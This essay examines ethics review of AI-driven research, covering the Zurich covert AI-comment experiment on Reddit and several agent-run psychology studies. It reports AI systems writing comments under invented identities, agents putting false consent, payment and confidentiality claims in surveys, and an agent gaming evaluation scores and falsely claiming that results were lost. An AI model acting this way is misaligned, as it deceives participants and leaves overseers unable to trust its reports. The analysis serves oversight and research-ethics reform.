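Linux is the operating system on most of the world's servers. Anyone can propose a change to it, called a patch, and developers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could hide security flaws in patches that looked like small repairs. They sent a few such patches under false names and planned to warn the maintainers before any flaw entered the software.

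The researchers did not ask their IRB first because they thought they were testing the process of checking patches, not studying people. When they asked afterward, the board agreed that the work was not research on human subjects. But people check patches by reading emails, and the experiment could work only by deceiving those people.

In April 2021 a senior maintainer suspected that new patches from the university were another experiment, and banned all its contributions. Developers then rechecked more than 400 of its earlier patches and found most of them sound. Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper. The Linux project has since written guidelines that let researchers study its public records freely but require developers' explicit agreement to any experiment on their behavior.

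The board's reading of the definition of a human subject, which depends on information *about* a person, was plausible. Its decision was still doubtful, because a record that a particular maintainer accepted a flawed patch is information about that maintainer. The main harm was to the community, which had to take time to check old work, and a review focused on individual maintainers could easily have missed that harm.

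### AI-written comments on Reddit

People on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has about 3.8 million members, post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI models to write comments there without telling anyone. The researchers have not made their names public.

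Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the method. In the first, the models were given only the post they were answering. In the second, a separate model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, a model selected one through a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted it.

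The comments earned deltas 18% of the time with personal information, 17% without it and 9% with the specially trained model, compared with 3% for human commenters. These figures cover 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers dropped those that had since been deleted. The people who wrote the other 583 posts were also subjects of the experiment.

Some comments used invented personas, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity and about 65% appealed to personal experience, which models don't have.

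The personas also weaken the scientific result. Willison (2025) points out in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the experiment may have shown only that debaters, human or machine, who can make up their life stories do better than those who stick to the truth.

### What the Zurich committee advised

The researchers wrote in their draft that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, and they gave the moderators an approval number. The Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the study in April 2024 as one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarization. But according to the university's summary of the committee's opinion, quoted in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee considered the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify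 their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

That was good advice, because the forum bans undisclosed AI comments and following the third recommendation would have ruled out the experiment in this form. The committee had identified the central problem seven months before the first comment appeared.

But the advice was not binding. Under its rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), the committee examines a project when the project's leaders apply and issues an opinion that is positive, negative, or positive on certain conditions. The rules give it no power to stop a study or to check whether researchers meet the conditions. It is unclear whether the committee's three points were conditions or suggestions, but the university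 said afterward that the committee's assessments are recommendations in any case.

Swiss law is stricter about medical research. According to the faculty committee's guide for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), research on diseases or on how the body works requires an application to a cantonal committee, but studies that collect only data on behavior usually do not. An experiment on political opinions therefore went to the weaker faculty committee because of its subject, however risky its method was.

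Responsibility became even less clear in September 2024. The university says the lead researcher left that month and began the study only afterward, so no Zurich researcher or student was involved while it ran. Swissinfo reports that the university therefore held the researchers responsible. But the university also formally warned the principal investigator, and the researchers were still citing its committee's approval in 2025.

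### How the method changed after the review

The moderators asked for the ethics documents, and the researchers supplied them. In their announcement, reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators say the committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on values. During the experiment, the researchers switched to personalized arguments and a specially trained model without consulting the committee first.

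The researchers pointed to a provision for group applications, which cover several related studies whose details are not yet settled. Under the rules of procedure, researchers should ask for a new opinion if a change means they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question on the committee's checklist that they had previously answered "no."

This test works poorly for a study that is already covert. Philosophische Fakultät Ethikkommission's 2022 *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* closely matches Zurich's current checklist and is probably an earlier version of it. Its questions include whether people will take part without knowing it and whether researchers will mislead them. For a plan to post AI comments under false names, both answers are "yes" before and after the researchers begin guessing each person's ethnicity and politics. Another question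 is whether participants will have to *reveal* sensitive information, but here software inferred it without anyone asking them. That leaves mainly the question about psychological harm, which researchers who believe their comments are harmless will answer "no" both times.

An agent could exploit the same weakness unintentionally. If its first design involves mild deception, it could move to much worse deception without changing any answer. The approved limits therefore need to specify how far each risk may go, such as which personal traits the agent may infer and whether it may claim to be human.

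### Whether anyone could have foreseen the personas

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that a committee should have checked whether the risks were no greater than those of daily life, whether there was no other way to answer the question, and whether the knowledge was worth giving up consent. It should also have checked whether participants would learn of the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, as a researcher needs a school's permission to work with its pupils.

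Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from being classed as low-risk, but admits that a committee might not have predicted it. That is a fair warning against hindsight, though in this case the danger was written into a prompt that the researchers planned to use. The prompt, which Willison quotes, banned lying about facts but let the model invent a character and describe things that had supposedly happened to that character.

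A committee member who knew how language models behave would have expected a model to invent a victim sooner or later, given that permission and the goal of changing someone's mind about sexual violence. The chair can call in outside experts when members lack the necessary knowledge. It is unclear whether the chair did so, or whether the committee ever saw the prompt.

In another prompt, the researchers told the profiling model that the Reddit users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data," according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. This was false. They also told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy, which made any caution its developers had trained into it less likely to stop the profiling. Boards that review studies with agents should read the agent's instructions as closely as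 they read a consent form.

A member of the research team read every comment before it appeared, which would look like a strong safeguard in an application. If the team did read them all, it approved hundreds of invented identities one at a time. Reading each comment protects participants only if the reader has a standard that rules out invented identities, and preferably the reader has no stake in the results.

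### How the university and the moderators responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, asking it to apologize, investigate, oppose publication, and require permission from moderators before similar studies. The committee's chair replied that the committee had investigated, that the principal investigator had received a warning, and that the committee could not prohibit publication. The chair also described the risks as "minimal" and the insights as too important to suppress.

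The moderators told the forum's members about the study on April 26. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. Within days, the publicity led the researchers to decide against publishing, which the complaint had not done. They later apologized.

Before that, the researchers had defended the secrecy. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that they argued people who have consented to a persuasion experiment behave differently from people who are unaware of one. They also considered their share of the forum's activity negligible, at 10 to 15 comments a day among about 7,000. The first argument has some force, but the second would justify almost any covert experiment on a large enough forum.

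Reddit's filters hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks, but the other 13 kept posting. The researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that an AI had written the comments. Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator, told the podcast Community Signal about recognizing one account as a bot during the experiment, suspecting that a foreign government was behind it, and not reporting it. The absence of complaints was therefore poor evidence that nobody minded.

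MacGregor thinks the researchers meant well and mostly blames a system in which nobody could tell them no. This argument is persuasive about the committee, but it does not excuse the researchers, who knowingly broke the platform's rules after being advised to follow them.

### Harm to a community and the rule on long-range effects

The researchers had argued that comments like theirs appear online all the time and would not traumatize anyone. MacGregor objects that this argument considers harm to individuals but ignores harm to the forum. Retraction Watch quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, who had a similar worry. She asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

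An American board would have had trouble accounting for this harm under its rules. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), it must find that the risks *to subjects* are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge expected from the research. Under the same paragraph, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy, as risks.

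A board has to weigh the risk that a comment from an invented rape victim will distress a member of the forum, because that is a risk to a subject. It has to ignore the risk that a propagandist will copy the method from the published paper, because that harm comes from applying the knowledge. The loss of trust in the forum is harder to classify. It results from running the experiment, so the rule on long-range effects doesn't exclude it, but it also affects members who never read an AI comment and were never subjects. A board could treat it as part of the risk to the members who did read one, though nothing requires it to.

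The rule is sensible. Without it, a board could block a study of policing or welfare because its members disliked the policies the results might support. Boards already disagree about consent forms, and they would probably disagree more about the future of politics.

But the rule treats benefits and risks differently. A board may count the discovery that AI is highly persuasive as a benefit, but may not count the help it gives manipulators as a risk. This matters little for most research, but it matters more for agents that search for whatever works best on people, because a method that persuades patients to take their medicine may also persuade them to stop. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review asks researchers about such uses, but only when they apply for certain grants.

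### Failures of judgment and of jurisdiction

Better-informed board members could correct an error of judgment, but they could do nothing about a study that never reaches them or that they have no power to stop. Both problems occur in these cases, sometimes in the same case.

| Case | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | The board and the regulator disagreed about whether the project needed review | Jurisdiction |
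| Facebook | A company ran the experiment and the university only handled results | Jurisdiction |
| Minnesota | The researchers asked too late, and the board saw a process where there were also people | Judgment about jurisdiction |
| Zurich, before the study | Researchers could ignore the committee's advice | Jurisdiction |
| Zurich, during the study | Researchers changed the method without asking, under a rule that left the decision to them | Both |
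| Zurich, after the study | The committee's chair called the risks minimal despite the fake trauma victims | Judgment |

Expertise in AI would have made little difference in the first three cases. In Zurich it might have exposed the danger in the prompts, but the committee's advice would have prevented the experiment anyway if it had been binding.

The Zurich case is therefore weaker evidence against prior approval than it seems, because the ethics review was only advisory. Under the Common Rule, an IRB could have refused the study, and the switch to personalized arguments would have needed approval in advance. Supporters of monitoring can reply that a binding decision would not have helped if the researchers had ignored it, and that checking the accounts in the first week would have revealed the personas. Both points are right, and they support requiring approval beforehand and also checking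 messages during the study.

Even a binding board's approval would not settle whether a community accepts the research. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who had ethics approval but later retracted their paper because it had distressed the community it was about. The article also cites a 2021 analysis of studies that used Reddit data, which found that only 13.9% of them mentioned a term such as "institutional review board."

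Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis of the Zurich comments did not need review either. They treated it as exempt because they studied public posts by software and used no information that identified a person. That is reasonable, since the harm had already happened. It also means the same comments could be a covert intervention for the researchers who posted them and an unreviewed dataset for those who analyzed them later.

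### Persuasion studies that boards approved

Boards have also handled research on AI persuasion without trouble. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three online studies in which people talked with language models. Committees at Oxford and MIT approved the research, as did a board at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. All participants gave informed consent.

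*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) came closer to the question the Zurich researchers wanted to answer. In four experiments, software matched each participant with either a human persuader or an AI and did not reveal which. An Oxford committee and the institute's board approved this design. Participants again gave informed consent, so they knew they were taking part in a study.

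Researchers can therefore hide that a persuader is an AI without hiding the experiment. The Zurich team would object that volunteers who know they are in a study may be more alert, or more cooperative, than people on a forum. That limitation is real, but it would have to be very important to justify giving up consent, because the experiments with volunteers could compare AI with people directly, while the Reddit experiment mixed the effect of AI with the effect of lying about one's life.

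There were other ways to study the forum. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, so no member received a message from the software. The moderators also say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, and they have a list of studies the forum took part in, although they would have refused this experiment.

These examples show that requiring consent has not prevented research on AI persuasion. They do not prove that boards judge AI well, because the researchers may have proposed careful designs that any board would have approved. An IRB also approved the Oralytics trial of toothbrushing prompts, a similar example from health research.

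### What boards now ask about AI

After the Reddit case, the Zurich committee promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before experiments. Its checklist for spring 2026, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit*, includes a question about whether a study might conflict with the norms of the platform or population it recruits from. In the explanation, the committee mentions online platforms with their own rules, advises working with their representatives, and warns that research can harm groups or society even if it respects each participant's rights.

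This question is not on the 2022 version, and it is unclear when or why the committee added it. It addresses the harm that MacGregor described and goes further than the Common Rule. But it allows researchers to depart from a platform's rules if they weigh the ethical implications and justify doing so.

Other parts of the process have changed less. Under the September 2025 guide, researchers can still submit group applications, which cover up to four years and can include studies they have not yet planned in detail. A change needs a new application only if it turns a "no" on the checklist into a "yes," and researchers are responsible for checking this themselves. However, researchers who collect data covertly must explain the deception immediately afterward and get written consent to use the data. On Reddit, that would have meant contacting the writers of more than 1,000 posts.

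The committee also limits what it reviews. The University of Zurich's advice to applicants, *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025), says the committee checks only whether a study meets minimum ethical standards, and asks researchers not to attach detailed scientific plans. This keeps applications short but makes a study like the one on Reddit harder to judge. The committee permits deception only if the expected benefit outweighs it and no other method would work, which is difficult to assess without the scientific plan. The profiling of users is partly a question for the separate office that handles data security.

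The process also wouldn't suit an agent that redesigns its experiment after every result. The committee meets about every two months and has up to two months to give an opinion. It can decide on amendments by correspondence, but reviewing 19 redesigns would take more than three years if each review took the full two months.

ZEVEDI, a German center for responsible digitalization, has published more specialized guidance for ethics boards. *Zur forschungsethischen Begutachtung von KI Forschungsprojekten* lists 26 criteria for AI projects and explains for each one when approval would be inappropriate, which makes it more useful than a list of principles.

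The MRCT Center's 2025 framework is better suited to systems that change, because it has boards decide in advance which changes need a second review. If the Zurich committee had done this and had the power to enforce its decision, it could have required a second review of the switch to personalized arguments. However, the framework is for clinical research, so a board reviewing an experiment on political opinions would have to choose to use it.

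No published study appears to compare boards' decisions with and without such guidance. There is some reason to hope that guidance would make decisions more consistent, since the only feature the animal research committees rated consistently was the one for which they had detailed criteria. But consistent decisions can still be wrong, and researchers may be free to disregard the guidance. Under the 2022 checklist, researchers were supposed to apply for approval if they answered "yes" to any of the main questions. The 2026 version has better questions, but applying is only recommended.

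## What AI agents have done when they ran experiments

In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, people chose the question and the method and used AI models to write the comments. In a few other studies, agents themselves chose the question, the design or the participants. These studies are more direct evidence of how fast agents work and of what kept them from misleading or harming anyone.

### A study that agents designed with approved tools

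Explore Science, a company in Brisbane, built a system of more than 50 agents that takes a psychology study from the first idea to a finished manuscript. A master agent assigns the work, and others search the literature, calculate sample sizes, write code and review one another's drafts. *Virtuous Machines* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes three studies the system produced. Several of the researchers who wrote the paper work for the company.

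The agents had limited freedom because people had already built the web page participants would see, with a visual memory test, a test of mentally rotating shapes, a questionnaire about mental imagery and a consent form. The agents decided what to investigate with these tests, how many people to recruit, which age and eyesight requirements to set, and how to analyze the answers.

The Bellberry Human Research Ethics Committee in Australia approved the research, and Explore Science confined the agents to the tools the approval covered. The agents then took about 30 seconds to write code to set up the study on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit and pay participants. They could have launched the study with one more command, but Explore Science had people check the draft and publish it by hand. Two experimenters watched for messages from participants while the data came in.

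The study recruited 288 people, of whom 277 provided usable data. The agents found no link between how precisely people remembered what they saw and how well they rotated shapes. In the other two studies, the agents tested new hypotheses on the same data. People with vivid imagery were no more influenced by the previous question than others, and memory precision barely predicted spatial reasoning. Each study took about 17 hours of processing and cost about $114, not counting roughly $4,500 in payments to participants.

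Ethics review protected participants in this case by limiting what could happen to them. However poor the agents' hypotheses were, participants would face nothing worse than established psychological tests and a questionnaire. But Bellberry never had to judge an agent that writes its own tests, so the case provides little evidence of how a board would handle one.

### A study without an ethics board

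The AI Village is a public project run by AI Digest. Several commercial models work toward a goal, each with its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat. In 2025 the goal was to design, run and write up an experiment on people. The agents ran on GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and had 30 hours over two weeks. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes what happened.

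The agents chose to study how far people trust recommendations from an AI. They planned an experiment with 126 participants and 90 variations of the material. One agent described rooms and time slots for in-person sessions, although the agents had no rooms, money or bodies. After staff asked them to reconsider, they switched to an online survey and recruited 39 people, mainly by email and on Twitter.

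The agents then discovered that their survey contained no experiment. They had asked for the last digit of each person's birth year so they could divide people among 18 conditions, but they had never built the step that would divide them. Everyone had answered the same questions, so the agents had nothing to compare. This account comes from AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a timeline that an AI model summarized and that may contain errors.

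The agents had no ethics approval. Staff did part of an ethics board's job by sending three messages to stop the agents from misleading people with promises of money, confidentiality and ethics approval. The promise of confidentiality was false because the Village's work is public. The agents removed it and added a warning that anyone could read the answers. GPT-5 separately drafted a survey that falsely promised payment and mentioned a nonexistent ethics review board, but never sent it.

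These promises are most likely imitation. Most consent forms in a model's training data mention confidentiality and an ethics board, so a model that writes a typical form will include these claims whether or not they are true. Prior review is good at catching this kind of error. A board member could have caught it in GPT-5's form just by asking which ethics board the form meant.

A board might well have missed the absent conditions, though. Tekofsky thinks the original design was good, and a board would have read that design, not the code behind the survey. Three of the agents tried the survey before the launch and did not notice the problem either. To find it, somebody had to compare the working survey with the plan. The harm was small this time because 39 people lost only a few minutes on odd questions, but if they had taken a drug, they would have borne its risks for nothing.

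Newer models have replaced all of these, and Tekofsky points out that students running their first experiment often make similar mistakes.

### Agents that redesigned their own experiments

In June 2026, two American teams reported studies in which agents used the results from one group of people to design the experiment for the next. These studies come closest so far to the kind of research that the amendment rule would slow down.

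In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had agents at Stanford University investigate why some series of coin flips look more random than others. Participants saw two series of heads and tails and picked the one that looked more random. An agent proposed theories of how people decide and wrote each one as a small program. Another agent generated 100 to 300 pairs of series, and software picked the pairs on which the theories' predictions differed most. Agents then put the experiment online, recruited 40 people through Prolific, waited for the data and revised the theories.

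The team ran this loop three times from the same starting point, with three experiments each time. In each run, the agents found a theory that fitted the data better than the four the team had adapted from the literature, though only slightly better in one run.

A single protocol from Stanford's IRB covered all nine experiments. The agent that built the web page had to copy a fixed template and change only the series of coin flips. It was not allowed to write or paraphrase consent text, and a separate program put the approved consent form in front of every experiment.

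Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) gave their agents somewhat more freedom in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*. Their system, AutoCog, studied how people choose between two imaginary products that several experts have rated. In each round, two agents defending rival theories each designed an experiment in which their own theory should do better. The agents chose the number of experts, each expert's reliability, the rating scale and the products. Another program rejected any design outside the limits the researchers had set, such as a maximum of 100 choices per person.

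AutoCog completed two series of ten experiments, with 25 people each, without researchers intervening. In the second series, it arrived at a theory its makers had not expected, that an extra point from an expert matters more when ratings are low than when they are high. The researchers then tested the theory on 150 new participants using preregistered predictions, and the results mostly supported it. When one option had a one-point advantage low on the scale and the other had a one-point advantage high on the scale, people chose the first option 58% of the time.

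AutoCog also simulated both theories and accepted an experiment only if 25 participants should be enough to tell the theories apart. If an agent used up all its attempts without passing, AutoCog ran the last design anyway. That may be acceptable for a dull eight-minute task, but a check that protects participants should stop the study if no design passes.

Both studies provide evidence that approved limits can work when language models design the experiments, which the earlier trials of health apps could not. But they are very mild tests, because an agent that may only rearrange coin flips or change the ratings of imaginary products cannot write anything cruel or design a harmful experiment.

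The same person could still have joined several of the nine experiments, because Prystawski and colleagues did not exclude people who had taken part in an earlier round. Judging more coin flips is harmless, but an agent that tests distressing messages would need a record of who has already seen some.

### Processing time, recruitment and money

In the INVESTED flu vaccine trial, sites that handed over their ethics review waited an average of 81 days for approval. Explore Science's agents could have completed about 114 cycles of 17 hours each in that time. Thinking of a study, planning it, setting it up and analyzing the data took about 11 of the 17 hours, so the agents could have completed about 178 cycles without the figures and the manuscript.

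These numbers exaggerate the gap. The 81 days were for a medical trial with heart patients, and a board would normally decide faster about a memory test, or find it exempt. The independent board that IFP consulted expected to review a simple study in about seven days, or about ten 17-hour cycles. The 17 hours also leave out the time spent recruiting participants.

Recruitment times have varied widely. The AI Village took two weeks to get 39 people, partly because bot-detection tests blocked the agents from several websites. The Stanford agents, who could pay $1 per person on Prolific, collected data from 40 people in 25 to 48 minutes. If they had run all nine experiments one after another, they would have waited at most about seven hours for participants. For short online tasks, people are available almost as fast as an agent can use them, so a week of review would be by far the longest step.

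Cost limits only larger studies. The table shows what it would cost to pay participants in 114 experiments. The figures in the last two rows exclude Prolific's fees.

| System | People per experiment | Payments per experiment | Payments for 114 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore Science | 288 | about $4,500 | $513,000 |
| AUTO-PSYCH | 40 | $40 | $4,560 |
| AutoCog | 25 | $20 | $2,280 |

A laboratory would probably run out of money for Explore Science's experiments before it ran more than an ethics board could review. But a small grant could pay for 114 of AutoCog's experiments, so cost alone will not keep the number of experiments within a board's capacity.

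Experiments without participants are faster still. In autoresearch, a program the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent changes the code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes, keeps the change if the model improved, and tries again. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or more than 23,000 in 81 days. But the comparison is meaningless because no ethics board has to approve these experiments.

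In OpenAI's work with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing proteins without living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 of them. The model worked in six rounds and saw results only between rounds, so it redesigned its experiments five times. If a board had to approve each redesign, rather than each mixture, it would have had five to consider.

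The number of redesigns also depends on the model. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours and eight powerful processors to improve scientific prediction models. Claude Opus 4.6 kept reading results and launching new experiments until time ran out, while OpenAI's Codex tended to start one long program early and wait for it to finish. If every redesign required approval, Claude would spend far more time waiting for approval than Codex because it redesigns more often, whether or not its experiments are riskier.

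### Which of these changes would need new approval

Bellberry works under Australian rules, and the AI Village had no review board. The table below therefore assumes that the Common Rule governs all of these experiments and that none are exempt, and applies the rule's amendment requirement to each.

| Experiments | What changed | New approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Explore Science, second and third studies | Hypotheses and analysis of data without names | Probably not |
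| AUTO-PSYCH, six redesigns | Which series of coin flips people compared | Not if the protocol allows any such series |
| AutoCog, eight redesigns | Experts, ratings and products | Not if the protocol allows tasks within these bounds |
| AI Village | Sessions in person became an online survey; confidentiality ended | Yes, for both changes |
| Autoresearch and the prediction models | Computer code | No |
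| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Chemical mixtures | Not from an IRB |

Whether prior ethics review can govern the experiments in AUTO-PSYCH and AutoCog depends on how the researchers wrote their protocols. If Stanford's board had approved only one specific list of coin flips for AUTO-PSYCH, each of the three runs would have needed two amendments. If each amendment took a week, review would have added two weeks to each run. Under a similarly narrow protocol, each AutoCog series would have waited four weeks. Princeton's protocol for AutoCog is titled "Towards a unified understanding and reliable estimation of cognitive processes," which could describe almost any experiment in the field.

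A protocol that broad lets research continue without delay, but it leaves unclear what the board thought it was approving. Neither team mentions in its ethics statement whether its board knew that agents would choose what participants saw. If a laboratory uses an old protocol written for human experimenters, letting agents design and launch experiments could itself be a change that needs approval, even though participants notice no difference.

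For Explore Science's third study, the agents calculated that they needed 566 participants, but they had data from only 277. Recruiting the rest would have exposed almost 300 more people to the tests, and a board that had approved a sample of 288 would have had to agree first. The agents used the 277, which made the study less able to detect a weak effect.

### How often agents cheat

A board that approves limits relies on the agent to stay within them, or on other software to stop it. It also relies on someone to report truthfully what happened. Most of the evidence on whether agents stay within limits or report truthfully comes from tasks without participants.

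In a pilot, Zhong and colleagues gave an agent the original papers, code and data for 12 scientific tasks and asked it to improve the published results. It severely gamed the evaluation in five of the tasks. Its methods included reporting only the part of the test it did well on, using the test data to choose its settings, changing how the score was calculated, and writing the answers directly into the program. To hide failures, it sometimes claimed that genuine results had been deleted by accident.

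The team then rebuilt the tasks so that the agents could not access the test data, a separate agent calculated the scores, and a third checked the records for misconduct. Four agents worked on 25 rebuilt tasks, and the auditors flagged none of their runs. If each agent tried each task once, that makes 100 runs, so the true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an agent would have a 46% chance of cheating at least once in 20 experiments, if the risk were the same and independent in each. The auditor was usually Claude Opus 4.6, and most of the work came from people employed or funded by Anthropic, which makes that model. But other companies' models agreed with it on the runs they rechecked, and all three companies' models caught every known case of cheating in the pilot.

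The most likely reason for the improvement is that the agents had fewer opportunities to cheat, not that they had become more honest. A laboratory can set up research on people the same way. The agent should not be able to edit the consent form, the list of eligible participants, the rule for stopping the study or the record of complaints. Something other than the agent should calculate the results.

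Zhong and colleagues add that an agent can game a score without bad intent. The original materials often did not clearly define the score or fix the test data, and agents told to improve the score exploited the gap. Vague protocols would have the same effect. If a board approves "healthy adults" without defining healthy, an agent rewarded for recruiting quickly has a reason to choose a broad definition.

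The talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, about work done with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, describes similar behavior in AI systems built to do research. The systems looked at test data during training and chose easier tests over representative ones.

### Reports that claim too much

An agent can follow every rule during an experiment and still mislead people about the result. Overstating results may be especially harmful in research with participants. People accept some risk because the experiment should produce knowledge, and exaggeration makes that risk look more worthwhile than it was. If the agent also writes the amendment requests, a board may approve a riskier experiment because of a promising result that the data do not support.

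Experts who reviewed Explore Science's three manuscripts found mild versions of this problem. They praised the careful data screening and the statistical methods. But the agents had made claims the data did not support, given different numbers of participants in different sections, and failed to discuss a significant relationship in one of their tables. In the third study, the agents were also unclear about a threshold, which was 70% in the registered plan and 65% in the analysis.

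The last error matters most for ethics review. Changing a rule for analyzing memory tests by five percentage points harms nobody, but a board would want to know at once if an agent had loosened a safety threshold by the same amount. The reviewers found the discrepancy because they could compare the report with the plan the agents had registered. For a study that carries risk, a program could make that comparison after each experiment.

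### Agents and the rules of research ethics

Few researchers have directly tested whether AI agents follow research-ethics rules. Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, says much of the safety work on scientific uses of AI focuses on catastrophic risks in areas such as biology and nuclear physics. It says developers also need ways to check whether agents follow the ordinary standards of responsible research.

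The studies on people provide only incidental evidence. The AI Village agents didn't recognize the problem with their promise of confidentiality themselves, but they corrected the promise after staff explained the problem. This suggests that agents are better at following a specific instruction about ethics than at working out what ethics requires, though it is a single case with old models.

When the Stanford team merged two versions of its agents' instructions, it accidentally left in two conflicting templates. The old one always showed the two series on the same sides, and the new one randomized the sides. The agents used the new one every time, which the team confirmed by reading the agents' code. That was a good choice, but the agents had no reliable way to determine which template the researchers meant. People can also make mistakes when they write an agent's limits, and a board that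 sees only the protocol would not find them.

A proper test would give the agent a reason to break the rules. Researchers could give it an approved protocol for a study of health messages with simulated participants, and arrange the results so that the protocol forbids the most effective next step, such as recruiting 17-year-olds or leaving a risk out of the consent form. They would record how often the agent took that step, how often it asked for an amendment, and whether it reported its actions honestly. If it broke no rules in 300 runs, its true violation rate would probably be below 1%.

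The researchers should run the test once with the limits only in the agent's instructions and once with separate software that enforces them. A board could then see how much protection instructions alone provide. Agents might behave better if they recognized that they were being tested, so the simulated study would have to look real.

### Who answers for a breach

If the Stanford agent had ignored its instructions and falsely told participants that the study was anonymous, the researchers named on the protocol would have had to explain this to the IRB.

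If GPT-5's survey had gone out, participants who never received their money would have found it harder to complain, because the form referred them to an ethics board that did not exist. AI Digest had set the goal and provided the computers, so it would have been the natural party to hold responsible for the promised payment. But no protocol named anyone as responsible, and no board could have suspended the study.

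The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* suggests that institutions may need new jobs, such as AI-validation specialists, to deal with the responsibility gap that Hosseini and colleagues describe. In these studies it is fairly easy to say who was responsible, but harder to say whether that person would have noticed a breach in time. Explore Science had two people watching for messages from participants. Prystawski and colleagues describe an agent that checked Prolific to see whether the data were complete, but do not mention anyone watching for complaints. Because 40 people finished in as little as 25 minutes, a researcher who was away for half an hour could have missed an entire experiment.

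A protocol for an agent-run study should name a person who is on duty while participants take part and can stop the agent. If nobody is on duty at night, the agent should not recruit at night. This requirement would slow a series of experiments much less than a week of review for each redesign, but it would not prevent the first participant from reading a harmful message.

### What scientists want to check

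Ai2's interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists give some idea of what such a person would need to see. The scientists are too few to represent scientists in general, and they may be unusually interested in AI because Ai2 found them through a network from its earlier surveys.

Many of them would gladly hand over time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. But they did not want to judge an agent by its final answer alone. Ai2 grouped their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several said they check an AI's answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle mistakes in confident-sounding answers, and about tools that find only the studies that support a favored hypothesis.

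Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and what information it used along the way. Even a correct result may be unusable if the agent opened confidential files without permission. In research on people, checking what information the agent used is the most useful of these to an ethics board, because participants can't tell that an agent has read their medical records and the result may look normal. A log of the files the agent opened would show it.

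The institute wants to turn these concerns into tests that scientists help to write. One would check whether a coding agent opens files it is not authorized to use. Another would check whether an agent that reviews the literature overlooks contrary evidence. These tests are still proposals, so a board cannot yet use their results to decide about an agent.

The scientists were divided between excitement about faster progress and worry about what would be left for people to do. They asked for training and for guidelines that are enforced. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach to students. Ethics review also depends on such skills, because someone who has never run an experiment will struggle to spot a bad one in an agent's log.
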